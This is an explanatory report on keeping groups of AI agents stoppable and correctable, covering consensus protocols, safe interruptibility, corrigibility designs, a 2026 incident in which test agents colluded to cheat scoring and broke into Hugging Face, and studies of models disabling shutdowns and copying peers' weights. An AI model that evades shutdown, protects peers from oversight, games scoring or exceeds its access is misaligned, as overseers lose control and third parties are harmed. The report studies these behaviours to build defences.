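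Raft, a widely used alternative to Paxos, offers a model for revisions that also replace members. Suppose the firm replaces members 6 and 7 with two new agents, 8 and 9. If members learn of this at different times, four using the old list (1, 2, 6 and 7) could approve one objective while four using the new list (3, 4, 5 and 8) approve another. Each group is a majority of the seven members on its list, but the two groups have no members in common.

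Raft originally used a transitional stage in which every decision needs both a majority of the old members and a majority of the new ones. The purchasing group would need five of each, because Raft, like Paxos, assumes that nobody lies. New members can't vote until they have caught up on the record. The remaining servers ignore calls for a new election from removed servers, which may not have been notified of their removal and would otherwise keep forcing the leader to step down.

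A simpler version of Raft's method, which changed one server at a time, later turned out to have a bug that could let two groups decide separately. Even its expert designers missed the bug at first, so the firm would be better off using an existing, tested implementation than asking its agents to improvise a protocol in conversation.

### Objectives that members settle by averaging

Some objectives are numbers. For example, the purchasing agents might decide for themselves how much weight, from 0 to 100, to give price relative to delivery time. An obvious method is for each agent to state a weight, average everyone's answers, and repeat until they agree.

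One agent that never moves can take over this process. Suppose six agents start at 40, 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60, and the seventh always says 100. After one round, each of the six has moved to the average of all seven numbers, 57.1. From then on, the distance to 100 shrinks by a seventh each round:

weight after t rounds = 100 − 50 × (6/7)ᵗ.

After 20 rounds the six are at 97.7, and they will eventually ignore delivery time altogether. The stubborn agent has a forcing veto, although it has not lied and has the same say as everyone else.

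In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analyse a defence called W-MSR. Each member assumes that at most F of the members it hears from are faulty. In every round, it discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below its own. If fewer than F values are on one side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values, including its own.

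With F = 2, the agent at 40 discards 100 and 60 and averages the remaining five values to get 48. The agent at 52 discards 100, 60, 40 and 44 and stays at 52. The agent at 60 discards 100, 40 and 44 and moves to 54.

| Round | Plain averaging: the six working agents | W-MSR: the six working agents |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |
| 1 | 57.1 | 48 to 54 |
| 2 | 63.3 | 50.8 to 52.5 |
| 3 | 68.5 | 51.7 to 52.1 |
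| 10 | 89.3 | 52.0 |

The stubborn agent still has a little influence, since without it the six would have settled at 50. LeBlanc and colleagues prove only that the working members stay within the range of their own starting values. In their simulation of 14 nodes, all starting between 0 and 1, a single stubborn node could lead the others to any value in that range. The firm can limit this influence by having the overseer allow only a narrow range of weights, such as 45 to 55.

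### When discarding values causes a split

W-MSR needs a well-connected network. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight nodes in two teams of four, where each node receives values from every other node in its own team and from exactly two nodes in the other. If one team starts at 40 and the other at 60, with F = 2, every node discards the two values from the other team as extreme. No node ever changes its value, so the group stays split even though none of its members is faulty.

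The condition that rules this out is called *robustness*. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two non-empty sets of members that do not overlap, at least one of the following holds:

- every member of the first set hears from at least r members outside it;
- every member of the second set hears from at least r members outside it;
- the two sets together contain at least s members that each hear from at least r members outside their own set.

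If faulty members send the same value to everyone, W-MSR brings the working members to agreement if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. If faulty members can send different values to different members, the network of working members alone has to be (F + 1, 1)-robust.

When all seven purchasing agents hear from each other, the first condition holds for up to three faulty members and the second for up to two. More generally, if all n members hear from each other and up to F are faulty, the first condition becomes n ≥ 2F + 1 and the second becomes n ≥ 3F + 1. The second is the familiar bound, and it applies when faulty members can tell different members different things. A shared noticeboard that shows everyone the same values would let the firm rely on the first, weaker condition.

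Sparser networks are harder to check, because the definition covers every pair of sets. Seven members have 966 such pairs, which a computer can check immediately, but the number grows very quickly with group size. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked the W-MSR proof by computer and found imprecise wording in the main theorem and several steps missing from the proof.

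### Experiments with language models

These guarantees apply to programs that follow a fixed rule. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models reach agreement when merely asked to. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents each started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, explained its choice and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success if all the working agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

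With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller, Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning the agents that saboteurs might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

The researchers then added between one and four saboteurs to eight working agents. Success fell further, mostly because runs timed out. In effect, the saboteurs could veto a result, but they rarely got the group to stop on a bad one.

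The voting rule may explain some of this. With four saboteurs, ending a run took eight of the twelve votes. If the saboteurs all voted to continue, the run could end only if all eight working agents voted to stop, so each working agent had a veto over finishing. A designer who copies a two-thirds rule without counting how many members might be faulty could create the same veto.

Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 working agents using Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. Some faulty agents pushed for high numbers and others for low ones. In one of the two conditions compared, software removed the B highest and B lowest proposals before the working agents saw them, where B was the number of faulty agents.

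| Variability setting ("temperature") | Faulty agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

All these groups were well within the bound, since 15 working agents and four faulty ones make 19, and 13 would have been enough. A suitable procedure therefore exists, but the unaided models did not find it, and giving them more rounds did not reliably help.

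The firm will not know exactly how many agents are faulty, but the filter also worked in tests where it was set for too many. The researchers had it remove six values from each end when there were none, two or four faulty agents. All the groups with the filter agreed, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% of those without it. The improvement with no faulty agents suggests that much of the disagreement came from erratic moves by the working agents.

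Each of these figures comes from only ten runs, and ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as about 70%. The faulty agents also did not know about the filter and proposed extreme values, which it is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer attacker could propose values inside the working agents' range. The models in both studies are far weaker than those a firm would use in late 2026, so current agents would probably fail less often. The finding that a software filter worked better than a warning in the prompt is likely to hold for longer than the failure rates.

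A filter for numbers doesn't work on sentences, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the idea to text. Each agent judges how far to trust the answers it receives, filters them, refines its own answer and repeats the process. The method is designed for tasks with verifiable answers. A choice between certified suppliers and local ones has no correct answer, which is another reason to leave it to the overseer.

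None of these experiments asked the agents to act on the number they had agreed on. A purchasing agent could quote the certificate rule word for word and still order from the supplier it used last month. The approval step above uses sample purchases because an agent's statement that it accepts the rule is weak evidence that it will follow it, and its handling of a tempting offer is somewhat better evidence.

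### How a minority can change a group's habits

The naming game, in which randomly paired agents score by choosing the same name, also shows how few agents it can take to change a habit the whole group shares. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) started with groups of 24 or 48 agents that all used the same one of two names. Each agent remembered its last three or five games. They then added *committed* agents that always used the other name.

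The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest of the group was 2%, or about one agent in 48, in one case with Llama-3-70B and 67% in one with Llama-2-70b. It depended heavily on which name the group had started with, because each model tended to favour one of the two names, and replacing the favoured name took more committed agents. Groups running Llama-3.1-70B went back to their favoured name without any committed agents.

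A revision that goes against a model's own leanings may therefore wear off without any sabotage. Ashery and colleagues also cite an experiment in which about 25% of a group was enough to overturn a convention among people, and the two agents left behind in the opening example make up 29% of theirs. If the other five purchasing agents learn from what their colleagues do, two that kept using the old supplier might also bring them back to it.

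They might equally have no effect. A choice between two letters of the alphabet has no consequences, whereas the purchasing agents work under written instructions and a compliance checker. The range from 2% to 67% is also too wide to support a prediction for any other model. The firm can test this by running a copy of its group with two agents fixed on the old objective and counting how many of the others drift back.

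### How an old objective comes back

Even after all seven agents have switched, traces of the old objective remain in their memories and in messages still on the way. A note such as "Supplier X is our best option" is a conclusion drawn under the old rule, though it reads like a fact. A delayed message from the coordinator may contain a request for a cheaper quote. A subagent that was offline during the revision may return with a list of uncertified suppliers.

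The firm can label every message and stored note with the epoch in which an agent wrote it. Software should then withhold plans, rankings and recommendations from earlier epochs from the model, much as Paxos members ignore messages from earlier ballots. The agents can work these out again under the new objective. Plain facts, such as a supplier's address, can stay.

Labels fail when an agent rewrites old material. If the supplier searcher reads an epoch 4 ranking and summarises it in epoch 5, the summary is labelled epoch 5 but still reflects the epoch 4 preference. Agents therefore need to lose access to the old material before the new epoch begins. Archiving it where only staff can read it keeps it available to investigators.

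Labels do not reveal habits either. In the naming game, an agent saw only which names it and its partners had used and whether they had matched. This information was enough to keep a convention going indefinitely. In an early stage of one test with Llama-3.1-70B, agents repeated their choice 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

Given these figures, the firm should probably clear its agents' working memories all at once. If it clears them one by one, each newly cleared agent will meet six others that still have the old habit, and will probably pick it up again. The interval between closing epoch 4 and opening epoch 5 is a good time to do it, since no agent can buy anything then.

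## How to train members that do not learn to resist interruption

Suppose the purchasing agents keep learning on the job, and the head of purchasing pauses the negotiator whenever it is about to sign a contract above £50,000. The negotiator is trained to win discounts, and it loses some with each pause. After a few months, it may still stop whenever it is told to, but have learned to avoid pauses by splitting large contracts into pieces of £49,000.

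### Safe interruptibility for one agent

In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford defined a *safely interruptible* agent, roughly one that learns the same things whether or not anyone interrupts it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, restate the definition using three components:

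- the *initiation function* I, which is 1 when someone is pressing the stop button and 0 otherwise;
- the *interruption policy*, which is what the agent does during an interruption, such as braking or holding all payments;
- the probability θₜ that the agent obeys an interruption at time t.

A developer can make any agent interruptible by having it follow the interruption policy with probability I × θₜ at each step and its own policy otherwise. The agent is *safely* interruptible if the policy it learns would earn as much reward as possible in the long run once the interruptions stopped.

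θₜ starts below 1 because an agent that always obeyed might never find out what its other actions are worth, and it approaches 1 so that the agent ends up obedient. One schedule that El Mhamdi and colleagues prove sufficient is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, with c between 0 and 1. At c = 1, an agent would still ignore about 7% of stop orders after a million steps. The schedule allows for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and a faster one should do in practice. Even so, this kind of learning belongs in a simulator, and a deployed agent needs a forced stop that works whatever θₜ is.

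Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates. Many reinforcement learners keep a number Q(x, a) for the total future reward they expect from taking action a in situation x. Suppose the action brings reward r and leads to situation y. *Q-learning* moves the estimate towards

r + γ × (the largest Q(y, a′) over all actions a′ available in y),

where γ is a discount on later rewards. *SARSA*, another standard method, moves it towards

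r + γ × Q(y, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the negotiator can pursue one large contract, worth 10 if signed, or several small ones worth 7 in total. The overseer stops half the large contracts just before they are signed, which leaves 0, and never stops the small ones. With γ = 1, Q-learning values the large contract at 10, because signing is the best action even when the overseer prevents it. SARSA averages the signed and stopped contracts to get 5, so the negotiator learns to prefer small contracts. Orseau and Armstrong's variant of SARSA removes this bias by drawing the next action, a′, from the policy the negotiator would have followed without the interruption.

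### Two cars on a narrow road

An agent in a group can also learn from interruptions to other members. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam is in the front car and Bob is in the one behind. Each car earns reward for driving fast and loses reward for following too closely. Adam often takes over his car and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob never intervenes. But when Bob's car is very close, Adam doesn't brake, because he fears a collision.

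Bob's car learns to follow Adam's closely. It receives a small penalty for the short distance but avoids the much larger one it would receive if Adam braked. When snow falls and Adam needs to slow down, he doesn't dare to because Bob's car is too close behind, even though his own car would obey him at once.

In the purchasing group, the head of purchasing might pause the negotiator freely before the ordering agent books delivery lorries, but hesitate afterwards because cancelling them costs money. The ordering agent would then learn to book lorries early. Auditing the negotiator would not reveal this.

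Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm does not help. Single-agent theory assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's own action, but what happens to Bob's car also depends on another learner and a frightened driver. The definition of safe interruptibility also refers to the best possible policy, and in a group, one agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Learning agents often do not settle on any stable combination of policies.

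Someone could also use interruptions to do harm deliberately. A malicious Adam could time his braking to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. An attacker with an overseer's password could likewise teach the purchasing agents harmful habits by choosing when to pause them, without instructing them to do anything.

### Learning that does not depend on interruptions

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore drop the reference to the best policy and look at each step of learning instead. They call a group of m learning agents *dynamically safely interruptible* if two conditions hold, whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the agents do during them:

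1. Some schedule on which θₜ approaches 1 still lets the agents try every combination of actions in every situation infinitely often.
2. For every agent i, with Qᵢ(t) standing for its table of estimates at time t,

P(Qᵢ(t+1) = q | Q₁(t), …, Qₘ(t), sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qᵢ(t+1) = q | Q₁(t), …, Qₘ(t), sₜ, aₜ).

Given the agents' current estimates, the situation sₜ and the action aₜ, the chance that agent i's estimates change to any particular new values q must not depend on how likely the agents are to obey interruptions.

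This keeps interruptions from distorting each learning update, but they can still affect what the group eventually learns by making some situations more common than others. If the group could settle into several stable patterns of behavior, interruptions may push it towards one of them.

A learning rule is *neutral* if its update formula does not use θ and if each recorded experience is independent of θ, given the situation, the estimates and the *joint action* (what all the agents did). Q-learning is neutral because it records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, and an interruption affects the reward and next situation only by changing what the agents do. SARSA is not neutral because it also records the next action, which may be the interruption itself.

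### When agents see one another's actions

*Joint-action learners* keep a separate estimate for each combination of their own and other agents' actions. Bob's car would have one estimate for keeping its distance while Adam's car cruises and another for doing so while Adam's car brakes. Slow journeys caused by the braking would lower only the second estimate, so they would not count against keeping a safe distance in general. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners are dynamically safely interruptible if their learning rule is neutral and they explore enough.

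The number of estimates grows very quickly with the number of agents. Seven agents with ten actions each have ten million combinations of actions in every situation. The theorem also covers only the estimates, not how an agent uses them to choose an action. If an agent chooses by predicting the other agents' actions from their past behaviour, interruptions affect its choices by changing those predictions. The authors suggest extending their second condition to anything that an agent's choices depend on.

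*Independent learners* see only their own actions, which is cheaper and more common. For them, Q-learning is not enough, as a very small example proves. Two agents, a and b, each pick supplier 0 or supplier 1 and earn 1 if their picks match. During an interruption, a picks 0 and b picks 1. Suppose b currently prefers supplier 1, picks at random a fraction ε of the time, and has its stop button pressed at every step. When a picks 0, it earns the reward with probability

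(ε/2) × (1 − θ).

With ε = 0.2, the chance that b chooses supplier 0 is 10% if b ignores every interruption and 1% if it obeys nine in ten. If b had preferred supplier 0, the chance would have fallen from 90% to 9%. Agent a can't see that someone interrupted b, so it learns that supplier 0 is a poor choice.

The fix is to tell every agent after each step whether any member was interrupted, and to delete the interrupted steps from the training data. In the steps that remain, each action leads to each outcome as often as it would if nobody ever interrupted the group. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with this deletion, independent learners that use a neutral learning rule and explore enough satisfy the definition of dynamic safe interruptibility.

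Deleting interrupted steps removes more training data in a larger group, because a step must be deleted for every member if any one of them is interrupted. If the overseer interrupts each of seven members independently in 5% of steps, about 70% of the steps remain, but at 50%, fewer than 1% do.

The developer must also keep the step that prompted an interruption, and delete only the steps during which members were being held back. Suppose one deal in five with a cheap supplier turns out to be fraudulent, and the overseer stops the group after every fraud. If the developer deletes every deal that ended in a stop, the remaining record contains no fraud, and the agents learn that the supplier is safe. The proof avoids this problem because, in its model, the decision to interrupt a step comes before the step's outcome.

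### What this leaves open for language models

The theorems assume that every agent sees the whole situation, that there are finitely many situations and actions, that the group can get from any situation to any other, and that each agent stores its estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work. They expect that a network might adapt too closely to the situations that interruptions create, and suggest training it more often on experience gathered long after the last interruption.

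Language-model agents are even further from the theory. Developers often train them with methods such as PPO, which make the actions a model took more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. In this respect PPO is closer to SARSA than to Q-learning. If the developer scores whole tasks, a purchase that the overseer halted will probably score badly, and training may discourage every step of it, including the honest report that led the overseer to halt it. The developer could instead score the work done before the halt without penalizing the unfinished task, but no theorem guarantees that this removes the bias.

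These agents also learn without any training. If a note in the shared memory says that the overseer paused a contract for being too large, the ordering agent may use it to plan around the next pause. Deleting the episode from the training data does not remove the note. A model that has read about off switches can also reason about avoiding one before anyone has interrupted it.

### Designs for agents that reason about being stopped

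Several researchers have tried to design an agent that has no incentive to avoid being switched off, however well it understands the switch. Their work involved one agent and one overseer. The table shows how such agents would probably behave in a group. Most of its entries are inferred from the designs, since hardly any of this behaviour has been tested.

| Design | Would it protect a peer from a halt? | Would it start an unstoppable subagent? | Would it pre-empt another agent? |
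|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for being stopped (utility indifference) | Yes, if the peer helps its task | Yes, if that subagent is even slightly better for its task | Yes |
| The same, with a penalty for spoiling a future stop | Yes, unless the peer's work would cost it heavily after the stop | Only if the subagent's work would not cost it heavily after the stop | Yes |
| Ranked safety values | Not by acting without approval, but it might stay silent | No, if every subagent inherits the values | No |
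| No preference about how long it runs | Yes, if the peer helps its task | Possibly | Yes |
| The goal of shutting itself down | Probably not; it may help to stop the peer | Possibly, to make sure of its own shutdown | Yes, while it is working on its secondary goal |

Most of these designs change only how an agent values its own shutdown. A negotiator that is indifferent to its own shutdown still loses discounts if the supplier searcher stops. In a group of seven such agents, each would accept its own shutdown but still have a reason to prevent the shutdown of the other six. Indifference to shutdown also would not have prevented pre-emption by the two advertising agents, which bypassed their manager because each thought the other's campaign would lose money.

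### Compensation for being stopped

The correction term that Soares and colleagues examined, which makes up for whatever a press of the button costs the agent, is an example of utility indifference. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, uses the correction

f = V_N − V_S,

where V_N is what the agent would have earned from that moment if the button had stayed unpressed, and V_S is what it can earn under the objective that applies after the press.

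In Holtman's simulation, an agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button, it loses 2 for each petrol car instead. They will press the button at the end of step 6, but the agent can give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby them for a delay. Without the correction, an agent that gains two steps each time it lobbies postpones the press for the whole run. With the correction, the agent does not lobby at any of the five levels of influence compared.

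The corrected agent acts as though the button press will never come, even when it knows the date. In one run, it spends the step just before the press building a faster petrol line that it never uses. A negotiator of this kind, told that the certificate rule starts tomorrow, might sign a year's contract with an uncertified supplier tonight. The firm should therefore keep the time between announcing a revision and closing the old epoch as short as possible.

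Holtman also lets the agent build a second petrol line under a subagent. One version of the subagent obeys a stop signal, while the other, which takes the same resources to build, keeps making petrol cars whatever happens. The corrected agent is indifferent between the two, like the agent that Soares and colleagues analysed. Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's prospects after a press would fall below 5. An unstoppable line would bring them well below that, because after the press it would lose 20 per step while the agent's own electric cars earned only 10, so the agent now builds the line it can stop.

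The penalty does not cover a subagent that makes only petrol engines, because the score after the press counts whole cars. If the firm's score counted only payments, the penalty would not cover the supplier searcher's five subagents for the same reason. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer subagents they can redirect, because their own plans may change, and his proof relies on this. He also suggests that society could make components with a built-in stop function cheaper than those without.

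A faulty member could also bribe another member to delete its own correction. In Holtman's example, an outsider offers the bribe, and the agent refuses four free petrol cars but accepts six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its own objective raises the smallest bribe it accepts to just over 5,000 cars. Holtman's proofs assume there are no forces strong enough to break the safety layer, and that assumption may not hold in a group with two hostile members.

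### Ranked safety values

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate scores. From highest weight to lowest, they reward waiting for a human's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights differ by enough that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a breach of any of the other four.

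Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, and any irreversible effect lowers a separate score by at least 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, which becomes a difference of 68 points with the weight of 34, while the task score can change the total by at most 2. The first advertising agent bypassed its manager for an expected gain of 0.02. With these weights, it would have waited, whatever it believed about the other agent.

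This amounts to the bonus for waiting discussed earlier, but the designer can calculate its size from the range of the task score, without knowing what the agents believe. The drawback is that seven such members would bring every email and order to the head of purchasing, who would probably start approving them without reading them.

An agent with these values would have to ask permission before rescuing a peer. But it could stay silent about a peer's hidden subagent without lowering its truthfulness score, because the score covers only the messages an agent sends. A version for groups would need to include a duty to report.

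Nayebi requires every new subagent to inherit all five values, and he extends his proof to agents that act over many rounds, but under very demanding conditions. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is at least the sum of the first four weights. One of the margins can't be larger than the fourth weight, and B is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent cares less than a ninth as much about each round as about the one before it, so it could hardly plan purchases for a week. The bound on failures also multiplies any error in learning or planning, by more than a billion over ten rounds if γ is 0.1.

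Checking a subagent is even harder if an attacker rewrites its values. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. He adds that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models. The framework is the only one of these designs that would clearly prevent pre-emption, but nobody has yet trained a group of agents on it.

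### No preference about how long to run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a pattern of preferences that is simpler to instil. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length and has no preference between any two of different lengths. POST and some further conditions together imply that the agent maximises its expected score while ignoring how likely each length is.

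Suppose a purchasing agent faces a 50% chance of early shutdown. It will earn the firm £200 if it is shut down early and £1,000 if it isn't. For £100, it can cut the chance of early shutdown to 1%. An ordinary agent that maximises expected profit pays, because paying raises that profit from £600 to £892. Thornley's agent compares paying with not paying separately for each shutdown time. Paying leaves it with £100 instead of £200 if it is shut down early, and £900 instead of £1,000 if it isn't, so it doesn't pay.

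Now suppose the same £100 would keep the supplier searcher running against the overseer's order, and the searcher's work is worth £300 however long the purchasing agent itself runs. Paying is now better at both run lengths, so the agent protects its peer.

Thornley mentions that this kind of condition could apply to any set of contexts that an agent should have no preference between. For a group, the context might include which members are running. Seven members have 128 possible combinations of running and stopped members, and nobody has tried to train agents to be neutral between them.

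Thornley's claim covers only shutdown, not how the agent behaves when it creates new agents. However long the creator runs before it is shut down, a subagent that kept working afterward might improve the results, which would give the creator a reason to start one. The creator would not spend resources hiding the subagent merely to avoid its own shutdown, but it might if discovery meant losing the subagent's work.

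This design has more training results than any of the others. The developer lowers the reward each time the agent repeats a trajectory length and prevents it from seeing or remembering the lengths it chose before, so its best response is to choose lengths at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds, and the agents learned both to do their task and to vary the trajectory length.

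*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to larger tests and to language models. Agents trained with the new reward were 11% more useful than ordinary agents under the PPO training algorithm and 18% more useful under A2C. Thorstad notes that usefulness is measured relative to the length of the run, so an agent that stops early can still score well. Cullen and colleagues then put two language models in an unfamiliar setting, where each could pay to influence when it was shut down.

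| | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, new reward | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing the shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

That is a large improvement for one agent, but it is less reassuring for a group of seven. If each member tried to influence its shutdown with probability 0.30, independently of the others, at least one would try 92% of the time. The purchasing group can withstand only two faulty members, and more than two would try 35% of the time, down from 92% at the original rate of 0.62. The models were answering test prompts on their own, so these figures show only how individual rates combine.

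### The goal of shutting itself down

The last design makes shutdown the agent's main goal. According to *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), Goldstein and Robinson proposed making an AI's off switch reachable if the AI has dangerous abilities, and offering it access to the switch in exchange for completing tasks. Conitzer's version puts the AI inside two nested sandboxes. The off switch is just outside the inner sandbox, which is just weak enough that any worrying ability would let the AI out. An AI that can't reach the switch works on a secondary goal, such as helping its users.

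The argument depends on strong assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level has to be enough to reach the switch. Developers have to test an AI between those two levels before they build a more powerful one. That AI has to press the switch at once, and the developers then have to stop. Conitzer offers the argument as a way to find the weak points and reports no experiments. A group adds another weak point, because members may be dangerous together even though no single member has enough ability to get out.

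Such an agent would not fight for its own survival, but it might do harm before it shuts down. Conitzer warns that it could first start other powerful AIs to make sure that its shutdown succeeded. It might also help similar AIs shut down. Under some theories of rational choice, an agent treats its own decision as evidence of what similar agents will decide, so it would take its decision to help them as evidence that they will help it. This reasoning would apply to seven copies of one model, which are about as similar as agents can be.

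In most groups that would be better than members who protect one another, but the compliance checker might still shut itself down and leave the other six members buying. The firm could make one member's shutdown halt all seven, but each member would then have a forcing veto and a constant incentive to use it.

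## How to test whether the group stops

Giving each purchasing agent a stop order separately could miss failures that appear only in the group. The two advertising agents would have passed such a test, because they deferred to their manager only when alone. Language models can also react differently to shutdown when they know of another model. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make decisions about shutdowns. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself 1% of the time when the set-up mentioned no other model and 43% of the time when it did. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. Not every model behaved this way, and some complied fully, so the firm has to test the particular group it means to run.

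### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off, and it meant each agent to work in isolation. Many agents had impossible tasks because of errors in the test. They looked for ways to cheat the scoring program, found that they could leave messages for one another, and came to believe that Hugging Face's systems held clues about the scoring.

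In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Two of the three researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers.

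A limit on faulty members fails here too, because the fault spread from one agent to the next. The agents developed their own signals, including HOLD, VETO and STOP, to avoid interfering with one another, and no overseer had any part in them.

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents are misusing an internal service. On-call staff advise that they need not stop the run. |
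| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| July 7 | The cybersecurity tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet. |
| July 11 | The intrusion at Hugging Face begins. |
| July 12 | Many of the agents' runs end, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. |
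| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion. |
| July 19 | A separate alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, and stops the tests. |
| July 23 | Staff have reported that everything running on the main model's family is shut down. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds another version from that family and shuts it down. |

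Hugging Face therefore ended the intrusion itself, and OpenAI took another week to work out that the agents were its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

A test that began with a stop order would miss two of these failures. On June 27, people saw a problem and decided not to stop the run. On July 23, the report that everything had stopped was wrong because the list of what was running was incomplete. A good test has to start with the alarm and end with a search for anything still running.

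The incident is weak evidence about whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop, since OpenAI stopped the tests instead of asking the agents to. The evidence also has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read well over a thousand long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI responded, so that part of the timeline relies on the company's account.

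### When one model protects another

The Hugging Face agents helped their peers to cheat. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Yujin Potter and colleagues studied whether models would also protect a peer from shutdown. Some coverage names a more prestigious venue. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety*, for example, says the study appeared in *Science* on April 2, 2026. That is probably a mistake, because the researchers had put the study online a few days earlier and ICML lists it among its papers.

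In each experiment, a model called the critic either graded another model's work or managed the server that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the critic did its job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. Nobody told the critic to prevent this. There were six scenarios:

- In two, the critic graded a peer whose results deserved a failing grade.
- In one, it could also change the setting that enforced the shutdown.
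- In one, the researchers compared its behaviour when it believed that people were monitoring it with its behaviour when it did not.
- In two, it moved or deleted files on a server that was about to close, and could save the peer's weights against instructions.

The critic learned about its past work with the peer from a company file, from its instructions or from a stored memory. The file gave a trust score out of ten, which was 9.5 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. Since a model may grade generously for other reasons, the researchers subtracted a baseline when they measured grade inflation.

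All eight models protected peers in at least some conditions, including peers they recognised as uncooperative, and they did so more for peers they had worked well with. The rate of up to 99% in the paper's abstract is the highest any model reached and should not be read as typical. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when a peer was present and 1% when it was alone, much as Yang found. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly protected peers openly, by refusing the task, calling the shutdown unethical and sometimes trying to talk the user out of it.

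### Objections and a replication

Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other* (2026) doubt that the models were being loyal. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai notes that models learn from human writing, and humans tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks that models are "just doing weird things" and that talk of protection makes them sound human. Others suspect that the models recognised the simulation and played along. Potter replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive.

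That reply is enough for an overseer, because the shutdown has failed even if imitation caused the failure. The suspicion about simulations is more serious, since a model that plays along with a story might behave differently on real tasks. Potter and colleagues partly addressed it by running the weight-copying scenario in two tools that companies use to build agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently, although the company and the peer in the scenario remained fictional.

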